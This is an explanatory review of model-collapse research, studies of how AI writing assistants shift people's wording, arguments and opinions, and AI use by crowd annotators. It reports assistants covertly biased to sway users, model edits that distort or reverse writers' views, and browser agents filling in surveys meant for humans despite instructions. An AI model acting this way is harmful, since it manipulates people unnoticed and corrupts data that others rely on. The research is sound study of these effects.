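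Dohmatob and colleagues also tested the idea on neural networks. On images of handwritten digits, gains from additional data slowed and then levelled off as the synthetic share rose. In a test with GPT-2, a small language model, moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed improvement. The team expected improvement to level off eventually, but did not show this. When they trained three sizes of model on synthetic stories alone, the larger models did better up to about 10 billion tokens and worse beyond about 30 billion, which suggests that using a larger model does not reliably prevent the problem.

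This conflicts less with the work on keeping old data than the two papers' titles suggest. Gerstgrasser's team asked whether error keeps growing from round to round, while Dohmatob's team asked whether it keeps falling as the dataset grows. They also made different assumptions about synthetic data. In the regression model Gerstgrasser's team used, synthetic examples are wrong only because the previous model had limited data, so they too become more accurate as the dataset grows. Dohmatob's team holds c² fixed however much data there is, which describes a systematic fault, such as a stock phrase or factual error that every model repeats, better than it describes random error.

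### What has changed since 2024

In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions of the term, such as any rise in error on real data, a rise without limit, the disappearance of rare content, and additional data losing its value. In one experiment, an image-generating model's error doubled by the fifth round and then stayed flat. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser's team cited the same graph as evidence that collapse had been avoided.

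Part of the original paper's case rests on the same confusion. In the bell-curve example, the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit because the mean drifts, not because rare values disappear. In an early version of the Wikipedia experiment, perplexity rose, fell back and settled between 12.5% and 50% above the first model's, which is a real loss in performance but leaves the later models far from useless.

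Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the catastrophic versions of collapse need conditions that developers don't create, chiefly the deletion of all earlier data. They also calculate that in the counting model described at the start of this section, the number of rounds before only one item remains is proportional to the size of the dataset multiplied by its entropy, a measure of variety. With web-sized datasets, this could take trillions of generations of models. But the rarest items start to disappear in the first round. Schaeffer and colleagues expect models to lose some rare content and leave open how much and how fast.

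Their conclusion is still disputed. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) holds that a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse and that recovery is nearly impossible.

*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on a growing set of synthetic data and broke down its results on school mathematics problems by skill. The skills that were already strong tended to improve, while the weak ones deteriorated. An average score could completely hide this change, so a developer who watched only the average might keep training until the weak skills were gone.

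### Synthetic data that developers make on purpose

Developers who generate text for training know where it came from, so they can check it, limit its share of the training set, and remove it if the next model turns out worse. A crawler may pick up the same words from a spam site without the developers knowing that a model wrote them. Dohmatob and colleagues show that the best weight to give synthetic data shrinks towards zero as human data becomes plentiful, but developers can apply this only if they can tell the two apart.

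She can also choose a method that keeps rare content in the data. Suppose she has a model rewrite a rambling forum post about repairing a 1970s tape recorder as clear instructions. The model supplies the wording, but the facts come from the post's author. If she had asked for repair instructions without supplying the post, the model would have had to rely on what it had retained from training, which may be very little for such an obscure subject. Rewriting can still introduce mistakes, and it makes the style more uniform, but it gives an unusual fact a much better chance of reaching the next model.

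Checking a model's output before training on it also helps. If a developer generates solutions to programming problems and keeps only the ones that run correctly, the test adds information that the model did not have. But the test only removes bad solutions, so it can't bring back a kind of solution that the model has stopped producing.

Developers now train models on the output of earlier models on a large scale. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), which presents NVIDIA's framework for generating synthetic data, cites a recipe for rephrasing web pages and a guide to producing trillions of tokens. The TinyStories experiments are evidence that such data can work, since models with under 10 million parameters learned to write coherent, if simple, English from stories by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that repeated training on synthetic data alone brings diminishing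 and eventually negative returns, and that models are more fragile when the data comes from only a few sources.

The effect of unmarked AI text on a large model is harder to determine. The language models that Gerstgrasser's and Dohmatob's teams trained from scratch had at most about 200 million parameters and learned from children's stories. Much larger models have kept improving while the AI share of the web has risen, so the contamination has not been catastrophic. But developers also improved their filters and training methods during those years, and the models might have improved faster on cleaner text.

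A direct test would be to train three large models on equal amounts of text, one on pages crawled before ChatGPT, one on recent pages about the same subjects, and one on the older pages after a model had rephrased them. All three would then predict human writing that none of them had seen, with separate scores for rare subjects. If the model trained on recent pages did worse than the one trained on the older pages, unmarked AI text would be the likely cause. If the model trained on rephrased pages did as well as the one trained on the originals, the problem would be the lack of control over what gets into the training data, since the rephrased pages are synthetic too.

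### How much human text is enough

According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the usual protection is to keep real human data in the training set. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) calculates how well this works under ideal conditions.

Write P* for the distribution of human text, meaning the probabilities with which people choose each next word in each context, and P_t for the model's version after t rounds. In every round, a share s of the training data comes from the latest model and the rest from people. A model with unlimited data and a perfect fit reproduces this mixture exactly:

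P_(t+1) = (1 − s) × P* + s × P_t.

Subtracting P* from both sides gives

P_(t+1) − P* = s × (P_t − P*).

Each round therefore multiplies the distance from human text by s, so after t rounds the distance is s^t times the starting distance.

For example, suppose people complete a certain sentence with "bright" half the time, but the first model does so 90% of the time. If nine-tenths of the training data in each round is synthetic, the next model uses "bright" 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 90% = 86% of the time. After ten rounds, the gap between the model and people has shrunk to 0.9^10, or 35%, of its original size, and the model uses the word about 64% of the time. If only a third of the data is synthetic, less than 4% of the gap remains after three rounds.

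The gap eventually closes completely even if the human share shrinks over time, as long as it shrinks slowly enough, for example from 1/2 in the first round to 1/3, 1/4 and so on. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the gap remains forever.

The gap closes much more slowly if developers keep all the data from earlier rounds. Once a model matches its training collection perfectly, adding more of its output enlarges the collection without changing its composition. Only new human text changes that, and each addition has less effect as the collection grows. Hardt shows that if a fraction h of every addition is human, the gap after t rounds shrinks roughly as t^(−h). If a tenth of each addition is human, about 80% of the gap remains after ten rounds, and halving it takes more than a thousand.

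Hardt's calculation is consistent with Gerstgrasser's finding that keeping old data prevents collapse, because keeping data preserves whatever the collection contained at the start. Gerstgrasser and colleagues began with the original stories, so those stayed in the collection. Hardt's calculation starts with a model that already differs from human text, so keeping the old data preserves that difference. Unlike a crawl from 2015, a crawl from 2026 contains AI text, so a developer who keeps it preserves that text along with the human writing.

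Hardt's result leaves out the sampling error that causes collapse. In his equations, a model that trains only on its own output never changes, whereas the bell curve with 100 values per generation narrows to nothing. With sampling error included, the result is still fairly encouraging. If 10 of the 100 values in each generation come from the original curve, the expected variance settles at about 95% of its original level. But ten human values have a 99% chance of missing something that occurs once in a thousand cases, so bringing rare content back takes a large absolute amount of varied human text.

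The calculation also assumes that human text never changes. If new words and events shift it by the same amount in every round, the model lags behind by 1/(1 − s) rounds. The lag is one round with purely human data and ten rounds with 90% synthetic data.

More importantly, Hardt assumes that models don't affect what people write. Suppose instead that a fraction c of the model's departure from human text passes into people's own writing. Each round then multiplies the gap by s + (1 − s) × c instead of s. With s = 0.9 and c = 0.5, the factor is 0.95, and 60% of the gap remains after ten rounds instead of 35%. If c is 1, the gap never shrinks, even if developers remove every page that a model wrote.

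## How AI use changes what people write, think and like

Any estimate of c, the fraction of a model's habits that passes into people's own writing, has to come from experiments. Most of these experiments compare people who have an assistant with people who don't, so they count text copied from the model together with habits learned from it. To measure the learned habits alone, researchers have to take the assistant away and see which habits remain in people's writing.

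### Edits that change the meaning

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) studied essays on self-driving cars that 86 university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each student had revised a first draft after receiving an expert's comments. The team gave the same drafts and comments to three commercial models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own.

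The students made modest changes in various directions, while the three models made much larger changes, all in the same direction. When asked for a general revision, the models cut pronouns by 40% to 60%, used 57% to 90% more adjectives, and added both positive and negative emotional words. The students' revisions typically changed such counts by less than 5%. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56%.

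Some AI edits reversed the writer's argument. One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so perhaps America was not ready for them. A model told to correct only the grammar wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but kept the conclusion that America was not ready.

In one trial, 100 American adults wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, 45 of them alone and 55 with the option of using GPT-4o mini however they liked. Among the 27 who relied on the model heavily, the share of essays that took neither side was 69% higher than among people who wrote alone. The heavy users found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were just as satisfied with them. The other 28, who used the model for information or advice or not at all, wrote essays much like those of people who wrote alone.

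The 69% figure is weaker evidence than a randomised trial normally provides. The study randomly assigned access to the model, but participants chose how much to use it, and those without a firm view on money may have been the most likely to let it write for them. Comparing all 55 participants who had the model with the 45 who didn't would avoid this problem.

Abdulhai and colleagues also looked at expert judgements. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, forbade AI-generated reviews in 2026, but Pangram's detector classed 21% of its reviews as AI-generated. The team compared reviews of about 9,000 papers that had each received one human and one AI review. Human reviewers were 58% more likely to criticise a paper's clarity, while AI reviews were 136% more likely to mention reproducibility. Scores were slightly higher in the AI reviews, averaging 4.43 against 4.13. The paper's abstract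 describes this gap as a full point, which its own results don't support. If a conference counts both kinds of review as expert opinion, it is selecting papers partly by a model's criteria.

### Paragraphs that writers prefer to their own

People can limit a model's influence on their writing by editing or refusing the text it offers. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested how much they do this. In the main study, 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs on three political propositions. A model then produced its own version from the person's agreement score, bullet points or finished paragraph, and the person could edit that version until it reflected their opinion. People edited it only 23% of the time, usually slightly, and preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases.

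Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing how the writers had produced them. On scales from 0 to 100, AI assistance made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme, 7.8 points more confident and 9.6 points more optimistic, and made their text seem 23.4 points more informative. The effects were in the same directions for ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek.

AI assistance also made writers seem more alike on 22 of 29 measures, partly because the models changed weak writing most. For example, writers whose own paragraphs seemed unconfident gained about 18 points in apparent confidence, while those who already seemed confident gained fewer than three.

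The finding on extremity appears to contradict the neutral essays about money, probably because Röttger's models were given a person's position to argue for, whereas the essay writers could ask for text before they had taken a position. AI may therefore push writing in different directions depending on the task, but within each study the direction was similar across writers, so the effect would not average out as noise would.

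Writers did not want some of these changes. When the team asked them how acceptable it would be for AI to make their politics seem more extreme, their average answer was 35 out of 100. Yet in a follow-up with 669 new writers, pop-up warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited the AI paragraph or preferred it. The team then trained reward models to pick outputs closer to the writer's own position. This reduced the distortion, but writers accepted the results less often. A developer who used writers' preferences for RLHF would therefore reward a distortion that the writers object to.

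Writing a paragraph before using the model reduces the shift. The average shift across the rating scales was 10.5 points when the model was given only an agreement score, and 4.8 when it rewrote a finished paragraph.

### Better stories that resemble one another

A model can influence a story even when a person writes the sentences. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories for teenagers and young adults. Some worked alone, some could request one three-sentence idea from GPT-4, and some could request up to five ideas. Another 600 people rated the stories before learning whether the writers had used AI.

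Access to five AI-generated ideas raised the stories' ratings for novelty by 8.1% and for usefulness by 9.0%, where usefulness meant roughly how publishable a story seemed. Most of the benefit went to people who had scored low on a creativity test beforehand, and the highest scorers gained almost nothing.

The stories also became more alike. The researchers converted each story into numbers representing its meaning, then scored its similarity to the average of the other stories in its group from 0 to 100. Access to one idea raised the score by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72 points. These shifts are small, but the scores of the unaided stories spanned only 8.1 points, so each shift is about a tenth of that range.

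This only partly supports the view that AI widens what people try. Writers with few ideas of their own got better ones from the model, and readers found their stories more original. But everyone's ideas came from the same model, so writers who departed from their own habits became more like each other. A developer who trained on thousands of these stories would get better writing on average but less of the rare content that models lose first.

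More varied suggestions might reduce the narrowing. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of predictive text, cites an experiment by Padmakumar and He in which the uniformity of people's essays depended on how diverse the assistant's suggestions were. It also cites work in which Indian authors who wrote with AI described Indian festivals and foods in more generic or exotic terms. The suggestions led these authors to write about things they knew well as an outsider might.

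Doshi and Hauser collected one story per person in one session, so their experiment can't show whether the model's ideas affected what people later wrote without its help.

### AI vocabulary in unscripted speech

People can't paste a chatbot's sentences into a live conversation, so speech is clearer evidence of what they have absorbed. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024, since extended), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues analysed 737,083 hours of podcast conversation published between 2017 and April 2026. They used an audio classifier to exclude scripted episodes.

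Researchers built a synthetic control for each word that ChatGPT favours, using a weighted mix of other words whose use had followed the same course before ChatGPT's release. The mix estimates how common the word would have been without ChatGPT. In science and technology podcasts, the share of episodes containing "delve" 13 to 18 months after the release was about 44% higher than this estimate (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). The increase was just over 30% in education and business podcasts and 9% in a sample across all categories. Sports podcasts showed a slight fall.

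Of the 36 words most typical of ChatGPT, 28 became more common relative to their controls and eight less common. The words that ChatGPT avoids did not become correspondingly rarer, so speakers may have added to their vocabulary without losing much.

To test whether ChatGPT had merely picked up words that were already coming into fashion, the team repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had launched in various earlier months. Use of the words most typical of ChatGPT did not accelerate until the analysis reached the real launch.

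An experiment tested whether talking to a chatbot can change people's word choice. The 496 participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that secretly favoured one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. The chatbot's synonyms were chosen at random for each person, so earlier habits can't explain the difference.

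Yakura and colleagues point out that people pick up words from human partners about as much as they do from AI. AI's influence differs in scale, because millions of people now talk to a few systems, while an ordinary speaker influences only the people around her.

The team concludes that human language can no longer serve as an independent anchor for training. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, which shows that c is above zero for some words for some time. People can easily swap "cup" for "mug", but they may be slower to change their arguments or beliefs.

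### Tracing "delve" from annotators to podcasts

The spread of "delve" may have begun with human preferences. On the usual account, annotators slightly preferred texts with words like "delve", RLHF trained models to overuse those words, the words appeared in scientific papers written with the models' help, and people began using them in speech.

In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) recreated the annotators' role with 400 people in countries of the Global South where English is widely used, because AI companies often hire annotators there. Participants chose between two versions of a scientific abstract with similar length and content, one with more of the words that preference-trained models seem to favour. After the researchers removed careless responses, 4,039 choices remained, and 52.4% of them favoured the version with more of these words.

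Training can turn a preference that slight into a strong habit. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a 52.4% chance of winning corresponds to a lead of 0.096 points in the reward model's score. If training fully optimises the usual RLHF objective, it multiplies the odds of one text over another by

e^(Δr/β),

where Δr is the lead and β is a setting that holds the model close to its earlier behaviour. With β = 0.1 the factor is 2.6, and with β = 0.02 it is about 120.

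Juzek and Ward had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, one with preference training and one without, continue 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. The preference-trained version used "nuanced" about 84 times as often, but the exact ratio means little because the other version used the word only about once in 2.3 million words. The wider pattern is more reliable. Of 32 words that earlier studies had identified as typical of AI, the preference-trained version used 28 more often. But the two versions also differ in other training, so the comparison can't show that annotators' preferences alone caused the change.

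Juzek and Ward excluded from their annotator experiment every text that contained "delve" or any of 20 other notorious AI words, because the public had already turned against those words. The table separates what researchers have shown about "delve" from what they infer from similar words.

| Link | Evidence | Status for "delve" |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators prefer texts with such words | Juzek and Ward: 52.4% of 4,039 choices | Inferred from other words |
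| Preference training makes models overuse them | Juzek and Ward: Llama with and without that training | Inferred, since ChatGPT's training data is secret |
| ChatGPT overuses the word | Yakura and colleagues: human texts compared with ChatGPT's edits of them | Shown |
| The word spreads in papers | Counts from scientific abstracts and peer reviews, which Yakura and colleagues cite | Rise shown, though much of it may be pasted text |
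| The word spreads in speech | Yakura and colleagues: podcasts compared with a synthetic control | Rise shown, with good evidence that ChatGPT caused it |
| People learn words directly from a chatbot | Yakura and colleagues: the picture game | Shown for other words, over three minutes |

Annotators' original preference for the words that models overuse may have had nothing to do with AI. Juzek and Ward note that almost all of these words were already becoming more common before language models arrived, and that annotators tend to be young. Models may therefore have sped up an ordinary change between generations. Annotators who skim unfamiliar text might also treat certain words as a sign of quality.

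The use of "delve" in speech peaked around mid-2024 and then fell. In the most recent six months of data, it was 35% below its expected level in the sample covering all podcast categories. By then the press and social media had made the word a well-known sign of AI writing, and later versions of GPT had begun to remove it from texts they edited. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers avoided it so they wouldn't sound like a chatbot. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed above their expected levels, perhaps because fewer people recognise them as AI words. If so, people can correct only the part of a model's influence that they notice.

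### Opinions after writing with a biased assistant

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which 1,506 Americans wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant that completed their sentences, and the researchers had secretly instructed it to favour one side.

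People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that it is good for society, and an assistant that opposed social media had an equally strong effect in the opposite direction. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and even those who spent four to six minutes on the post moved towards the assistant's view, so accepting suggestions without thinking can't fully explain the effect.

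In a survey after the task, 45% of the people with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Survey answers shifted by about 0.2 standard deviations in either direction, and the posts shifted by about 0.5. If the two scales are roughly comparable, around 40% of the change in people's writing also appeared in the opinions they gave without the assistant.

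Few participants noticed the bias. Only 10% of those who probably already agreed with the assistant's side, and 30% of those who disagreed, thought its suggestions were unbalanced. Interviews in *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggest how this can happen. Two participants said they read an opinionated assistant's first suggestions in full, agreed with them, and then accepted new ones without reading to the end. Participants still felt in control of what they wrote.

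The researchers surveyed people within minutes of the writing task, and did not ask for their opinions beforehand for fear of making them commit to those opinions. A larger study, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues, 2026), has since found that attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, a summary on the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that the shift was about half a point on a five-point scale and occurred even in people who did not accept the suggested text.

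The newer study also compared biased suggestions with ready-written arguments. Digital Watch reports in *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* that the suggestions changed opinions more, and that warnings before or after the task did not prevent the change. The researchers attribute this to people writing the biased view themselves. Psychologists have long known that arguing for a position can make people believe it. A user who works each suggestion into her own sentences may therefore be no safer than one who copies a finished argument.

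In both studies, the researchers deliberately biased the assistant. Commercial assistants are presumably less biased, so their effect on any single opinion is probably smaller. But *IssueBench* (2025), which combines 212 political issues with thousands of realistic writing requests, reports that the models it tested had very similar biases on most issues. Small effects on the users of competing products can therefore add up across the population, whereas opposing biases would partly cancel out.

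People who never use an AI assistant can still encounter its influence in other people's writing. In the final part of their project, Röttger and colleagues recruited 8,798 more readers, and found that they trusted AI-assisted writers more than unassisted ones. The more the AI writing distorted the writer's views and character, the more persuasive the readers found it.

### Bias passed from people to AI and back

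In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) followed a bias from one group of people into an AI system and then into another group. In the first experiment, 50 participants saw arrays of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were sadder, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on these answers chose it 65% of the time.

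The classifier exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy. If someone ignores the faces and says "sad" at random 53% of the time, the faces give no clue to the next answer, so the best guess is always "sad". When the researchers trained a classifier on labels like these, it classified every array as sad. When they used accurate labels with the same small bias, the classifier reproduced the bias without enlarging it. Preference data is also noisy, so a slight bias among annotators could be exaggerated in the same way.

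New participants then judged arrays, saw the classifier's answer to each one, and could change their own. They had chosen "more sad" 49.9% of the time before using the classifier. This rose to 56.3% over 300 trials with it, and to 61.4% in the last block of trials. These figures include only the answers participants gave before seeing the classifier's answer to that array, so they had learned the bias and weren't simply deferring to the classifier.

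Participants who saw other people's answers instead of the classifier's did not become more biased. When the researchers passed off the classifier as a human, participants' bias grew, but by less than when they knew it was AI. Trust in AI therefore explains part of the effect. The rest probably comes from the classifier's bias being stronger and more consistent than people's scattered errors, which makes it easier to learn.

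The experiment gives a rough value for c. The new participants took on about 40% of the classifier's bias on average, and about three-quarters by the last block. These values are high, and they come from a task that makes a bias easy to learn, because participants make an ambiguous judgement hundreds of times and the classifier is biased in the same direction throughout. They would not apply directly to someone who asks a chatbot for help with an email.

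This kind of influence can also be beneficial. Glickman and Sharot found that people who worked with an accurate AI system made better judgements. Data from those people would be more accurate, though less independent by the strict definition.

### Whether the effects last

Most of these experiments began and ended on the same day. Jakesch's participants took the survey minutes after the writing task, Yakura's picture game left a three-minute gap, and Glickman and Sharot measured the learned bias while participants were still seeing the classifier's answers. The podcast data covers more than three years after ChatGPT's release, but it tracks word use across a population, so it can't show how long any one speaker kept using a word.

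There is reason to expect AI's effects on people's judgments and opinions to fade. The people who judged faces without AI became less biased with practice. *When Stereotypes GTG* describes research in which examples that contradict a stereotype changed people's implicit biases only briefly, and notes that weakly held attitudes are easier to shift than deeply held ones. A mild opinion about social media that AI has shifted may therefore shift back just as easily.

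But someone who uses an assistant every day has little time to recover. Suppose that each day's use shifts an opinion by 0.2 standard deviations and that half of the accumulated shift fades before the next day. The shift then settles at 0.4 after each session and 0.2 before the next, so it persists as long as the daily use does. These figures are probably too high, because they assume that every session adds the same amount, even when the assistant repeats a suggestion.

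In a study by Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and colleagues, which Communications of the ACM describes in *Role Reversals*, participants played a bargaining game in which one player can reject an unfair offer at a cost to both. Those who believed their choices would train an AI system rejected more unfair offers, apparently to teach it fairness, and they kept doing so later with no AI involved. They were responding to the idea of training a model, not to a model's output. The study suggests that a habit formed around AI can persist, and that asking people for training data can alter what they provide.

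### Preferring AI work and learning to like it

In blind comparisons, many readers like AI writing. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) collected 10,920 judgements from 516 college-educated general readers and 28 readers with a graduate degree in creative writing. When the AI models worked from prompts alone, general readers chose the AI text for quality 50% to 62% of the time, depending on the model. The trained readers favoured the human text by odds of nearly eight to one. (The preference in the title concerns models with further training on authors' books.)

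The general readers also disagreed among themselves. Their kappa for writing quality was 0.08, barely above chance, compared with 0.41 for the trained readers. A majority in favour of AI text can therefore hide many different tastes. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) similarly found that groups of readers consistently valued different features of a story. It also found that AI stories did well with a group when they had the features that group valued, which were often present in the human stories it liked too.

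None of this is evidence that AI shaped anyone's taste. Developers train models on people's preferences so that people will like the output, and a model that succeeds will win blind comparisons even among readers who have never seen AI prose. Readers could equally prefer AI text because it is better written, or because they have spent months reading similar text. A single comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

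Comparing people by their experience with AI doesn't show whether using it changes what they like, either. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) reports that readers who rated their own AI literacy higher were more tolerant of writers who had used AI. Familiarity with AI may have made them more tolerant, or people who already liked AI may have been more likely to learn to use it. The gap between trained and general readers is ambiguous in the same way. Years of studying literature may have changed the trained readers' taste, or people with that taste may have chosen to study writing.

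A broader objection is that taste has never been independent. Publishers, radio stations and teachers shaped it long before AI, and the anthropologist Nick Seaver, quoted in Communications of the ACM, describes music recommendation algorithms as active participants in making taste. This is a good reply to the idea that human taste was untouched before AI, but it matters less for correcting models. A listener whose taste came from the radio can still reveal a fault in a chatbot, because the chatbot did not get her used to it. Recommendation systems are a closer parallel because they also learn from choices they have influenced. But most of them choose among works that people made, whereas a generative model can also produce the works.

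Some randomised evidence shows that exposure can change a preference, though only between words. At the end of Yakura's picture game, participants chose which of two labels they preferred for an object. They chose the label the chatbot had used 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The evidence for fiction is weaker. In Doshi and Hauser's study, evaluators reported that stories from writers with access to five AI ideas did more to change what they expected of future stories, but nobody tested whether the evaluators' later choices changed.

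To test whether reading AI stories changes people's taste in prose, researchers could randomly assign people to read either AI or human stories for several weeks, then have them choose between new, unlabeled AI and human stories at the end and again some months later. Some of the new AI stories would come from a model that no participant had read before. If the people who had read AI stories chose more AI work than the others did, exposure would have changed their taste. If they also chose more stories from the unfamiliar model, they would have learned to like something that AI models share, and a developer could not restore independence simply by having one company's users judge another company's model.

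## How AI use by annotators affects training labels and test scores

An annotator can pass on a model's errors even if AI has never changed her own views. An annotator paid a fixed sum per task can paste the task into a chatbot and submit its answer as her own. For that label, c is 1, because all of the model's error enters the human data.

### How often crowd workers use AI

Researchers and companies hire people for short online tasks through crowd work platforms such as Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) made an early estimate of AI use by crowd workers, about six months after ChatGPT's release. They paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers a dollar per summary to condense medical abstracts to about 100 words. They trained a classifier to distinguish between summaries people had written for an older study and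 summaries written by ChatGPT. Of the 46 new summaries, it classed 46% as AI-generated with a cutoff of 50% probability, and 33% with a cutoff of 98%. Because there were so few summaries, the confidence intervals for the two figures together range from 20% to 61%.

*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* repeated the task with 161 workers on Prolific four to six weeks later, and again estimated AI use at about a third. The researchers had chosen a task that is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot, so these rates are probably higher than in most crowd work at the time.

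In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a five-minute survey about privacy and drones on Prolific and Mechanical Turk. They counted participants as probable AI users if they admitted using AI or if their copying and pasting suggested it. Probable AI users made up 8% of the 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of the 49 on Mechanical Turk.

Neither figure is precise. The 8% represents four people, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%. On Mechanical Turk, 41% of participants had closely related internet addresses, so a few operators running many accounts may be responsible for much of the total. Xu and Malkin couldn't confirm who had used AI, and they would have missed anyone who retyped a chatbot's answer. The fall on Prolific from a third to 8% doesn't show that AI use declined, because the task and the detection method had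 both changed.

A study that Prolific funded found even less AI use among participants from 12 survey companies, flagging fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* It flagged about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. Prolific validated its detection tool on entire surveys completed by AI agents, so the study may not show how many people ask a chatbot for a single paragraph. The participants also had records of reliable work. The political scientist Sean Westwood, who had shown that AI could complete such surveys undetected, objected that outsiders can't check the result because Prolific hasn't given them access to the tool.

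Self-reports suggest that occasional AI use is common. In *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*, Zulkey (2024) reports that a third of online survey takers say they have used tools like ChatGPT to answer questions. This is consistent with a rate of 8% in one short survey if most of them use AI only occasionally. Self-reports are also a poor guide to whether someone used AI on a particular task. None of Xu and Malkin's participants on Prolific admitted using AI, and in the earlier Prolific study, only 11 of the 31 workers with the clearest signs of AI use admitted it.

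Workers may soon not need to copy and paste, because some AI agents can operate a web browser themselves. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin told three such agents to fill out the drone survey. Perplexity's agent completed it in all ten attempts and Claude in five, while Gemini refused every time because the consent form called for human answers. When the survey itself asked participants not to use AI, Claude also refused, but Perplexity still completed 7 of 30 attempts.

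In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had seen signs of AI use. The figure was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, perhaps because they had run more studies. The survey didn't measure what fraction of answers came from AI, and researchers who had seen AI use may have been more likely to respond.

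The survey shows how AI answers can end up in training and test data. Of the same 100 researchers, 58 had used crowd work to evaluate model outputs and 38 to train models. Six of the 44 who had seen AI answers said they had kept some in their data without marking them. Nine of the 155 respondents admitted to using AI on parts of the survey.

### Why a ban does not always improve the data

Researchers can reduce workers' AI use without getting better answers. In a second experiment, with 720 workers, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* tested asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to use, for example by showing the abstract as an image so that they couldn't copy the text. Combining a direct request with an image cut estimated AI use from 27.6% to 15.9%. But direct requests led workers to include fewer of the abstract's essential keywords, possibly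 because they became wary of borrowing its wording.

Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting for another 51 people on Mechanical Turk. At least 27.5% still seemed to use AI, compared with 83.7% without the block. However, 29.4% of the responses were now plainly poor, such as "traffic jam" in answer to a question about data policy. On Prolific, where the team only asked people to promise not to use AI, suspected use fell from four people in 50 to none, but this could be chance.

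Whether AI answers are a problem depends on what the data is for. In the summary study, the suspected AI summaries kept 40% of the essential keywords, compared with 31% for the human ones, so a developer who wanted good summaries might welcome the AI ones. But they were also much more alike, scoring 45.6% on a measure of homogeneity, compared with 27.1% for the human summaries. The stories that people wrote with GPT-4's ideas were likewise typically better but less varied.

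When a survey asks what people want, an answer from a model is wrong data, even if it is fluent. Xu and Malkin asked survey participants how drone operators should handle personal data. About 30% of the apparently human answers asked for its deletion, compared with 11% of the suspected AI answers. The suspected AI answers typically listed four separate concerns, while people mentioned one. The survey also asked whom participants would most like to have dinner with. Sixteen of the 46 suspected AI responses named a scientist or technologist, most often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with only one of the other 153. A model trained on these answers would greatly overestimate how often people choose scientists and technologists.

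### Annotators who work for AI companies

Crowd workers once directly supplied preference data for leading models. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what AI companies disclose about their training, notes that Anthropic relied mainly on Mechanical Turk workers for a 2022 paper on RLHF and did not screen them by how well they agreed with others. Those workers couldn't have used ChatGPT, which did not yet exist. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic has said only that it works with several "data work platforms" that recruit and manage the workers.

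Some of the annotators who now work for AI companies use AI to do their work. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that multiple OpenAI contractors had lost their jobs for it. According to International Business Times' summary of the investigation, *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, one worker said that colleagues used AI "all the time" and that the company had caught many of them. Mercor, a firm that supplies some of the contractors, said it forbids AI use and immediately removes anyone it catches. According to internal documents described by Futurism, contractors on a programme that the data company Scale AI ran for Google in 2023 and 2024 also submitted spam that included "GPT-generated thought processes".

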